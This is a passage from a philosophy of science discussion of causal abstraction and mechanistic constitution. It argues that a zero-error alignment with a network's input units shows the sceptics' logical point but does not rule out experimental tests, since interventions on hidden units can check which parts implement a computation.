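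Finally, one could hold that no error is small enough to license a constitution claim, because commuting is not the same as constituting. Craver and colleagues imply this when they say that successful manipulation is evidence for the continuous process in a mechanism, not what that process consists in. Baumgartner and Casini imply it too, since they think purely causal models can fit all the data. By contrast, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* tentatively treats its criterion as sufficient for implementation.

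The alignment of S with the input units supports the sceptics' logical point, since its error is zero but the parts are wrong. It doesn't show that experiments can't test the constitution claim. The input units don't lie between input and output, and a researcher can test for a part that does by intervening on the hidden units. Interventions that make h1 and h2 differ also reveal the check on h2. In both cases she needs an additional experiment, and a lower error on the original one would not help.
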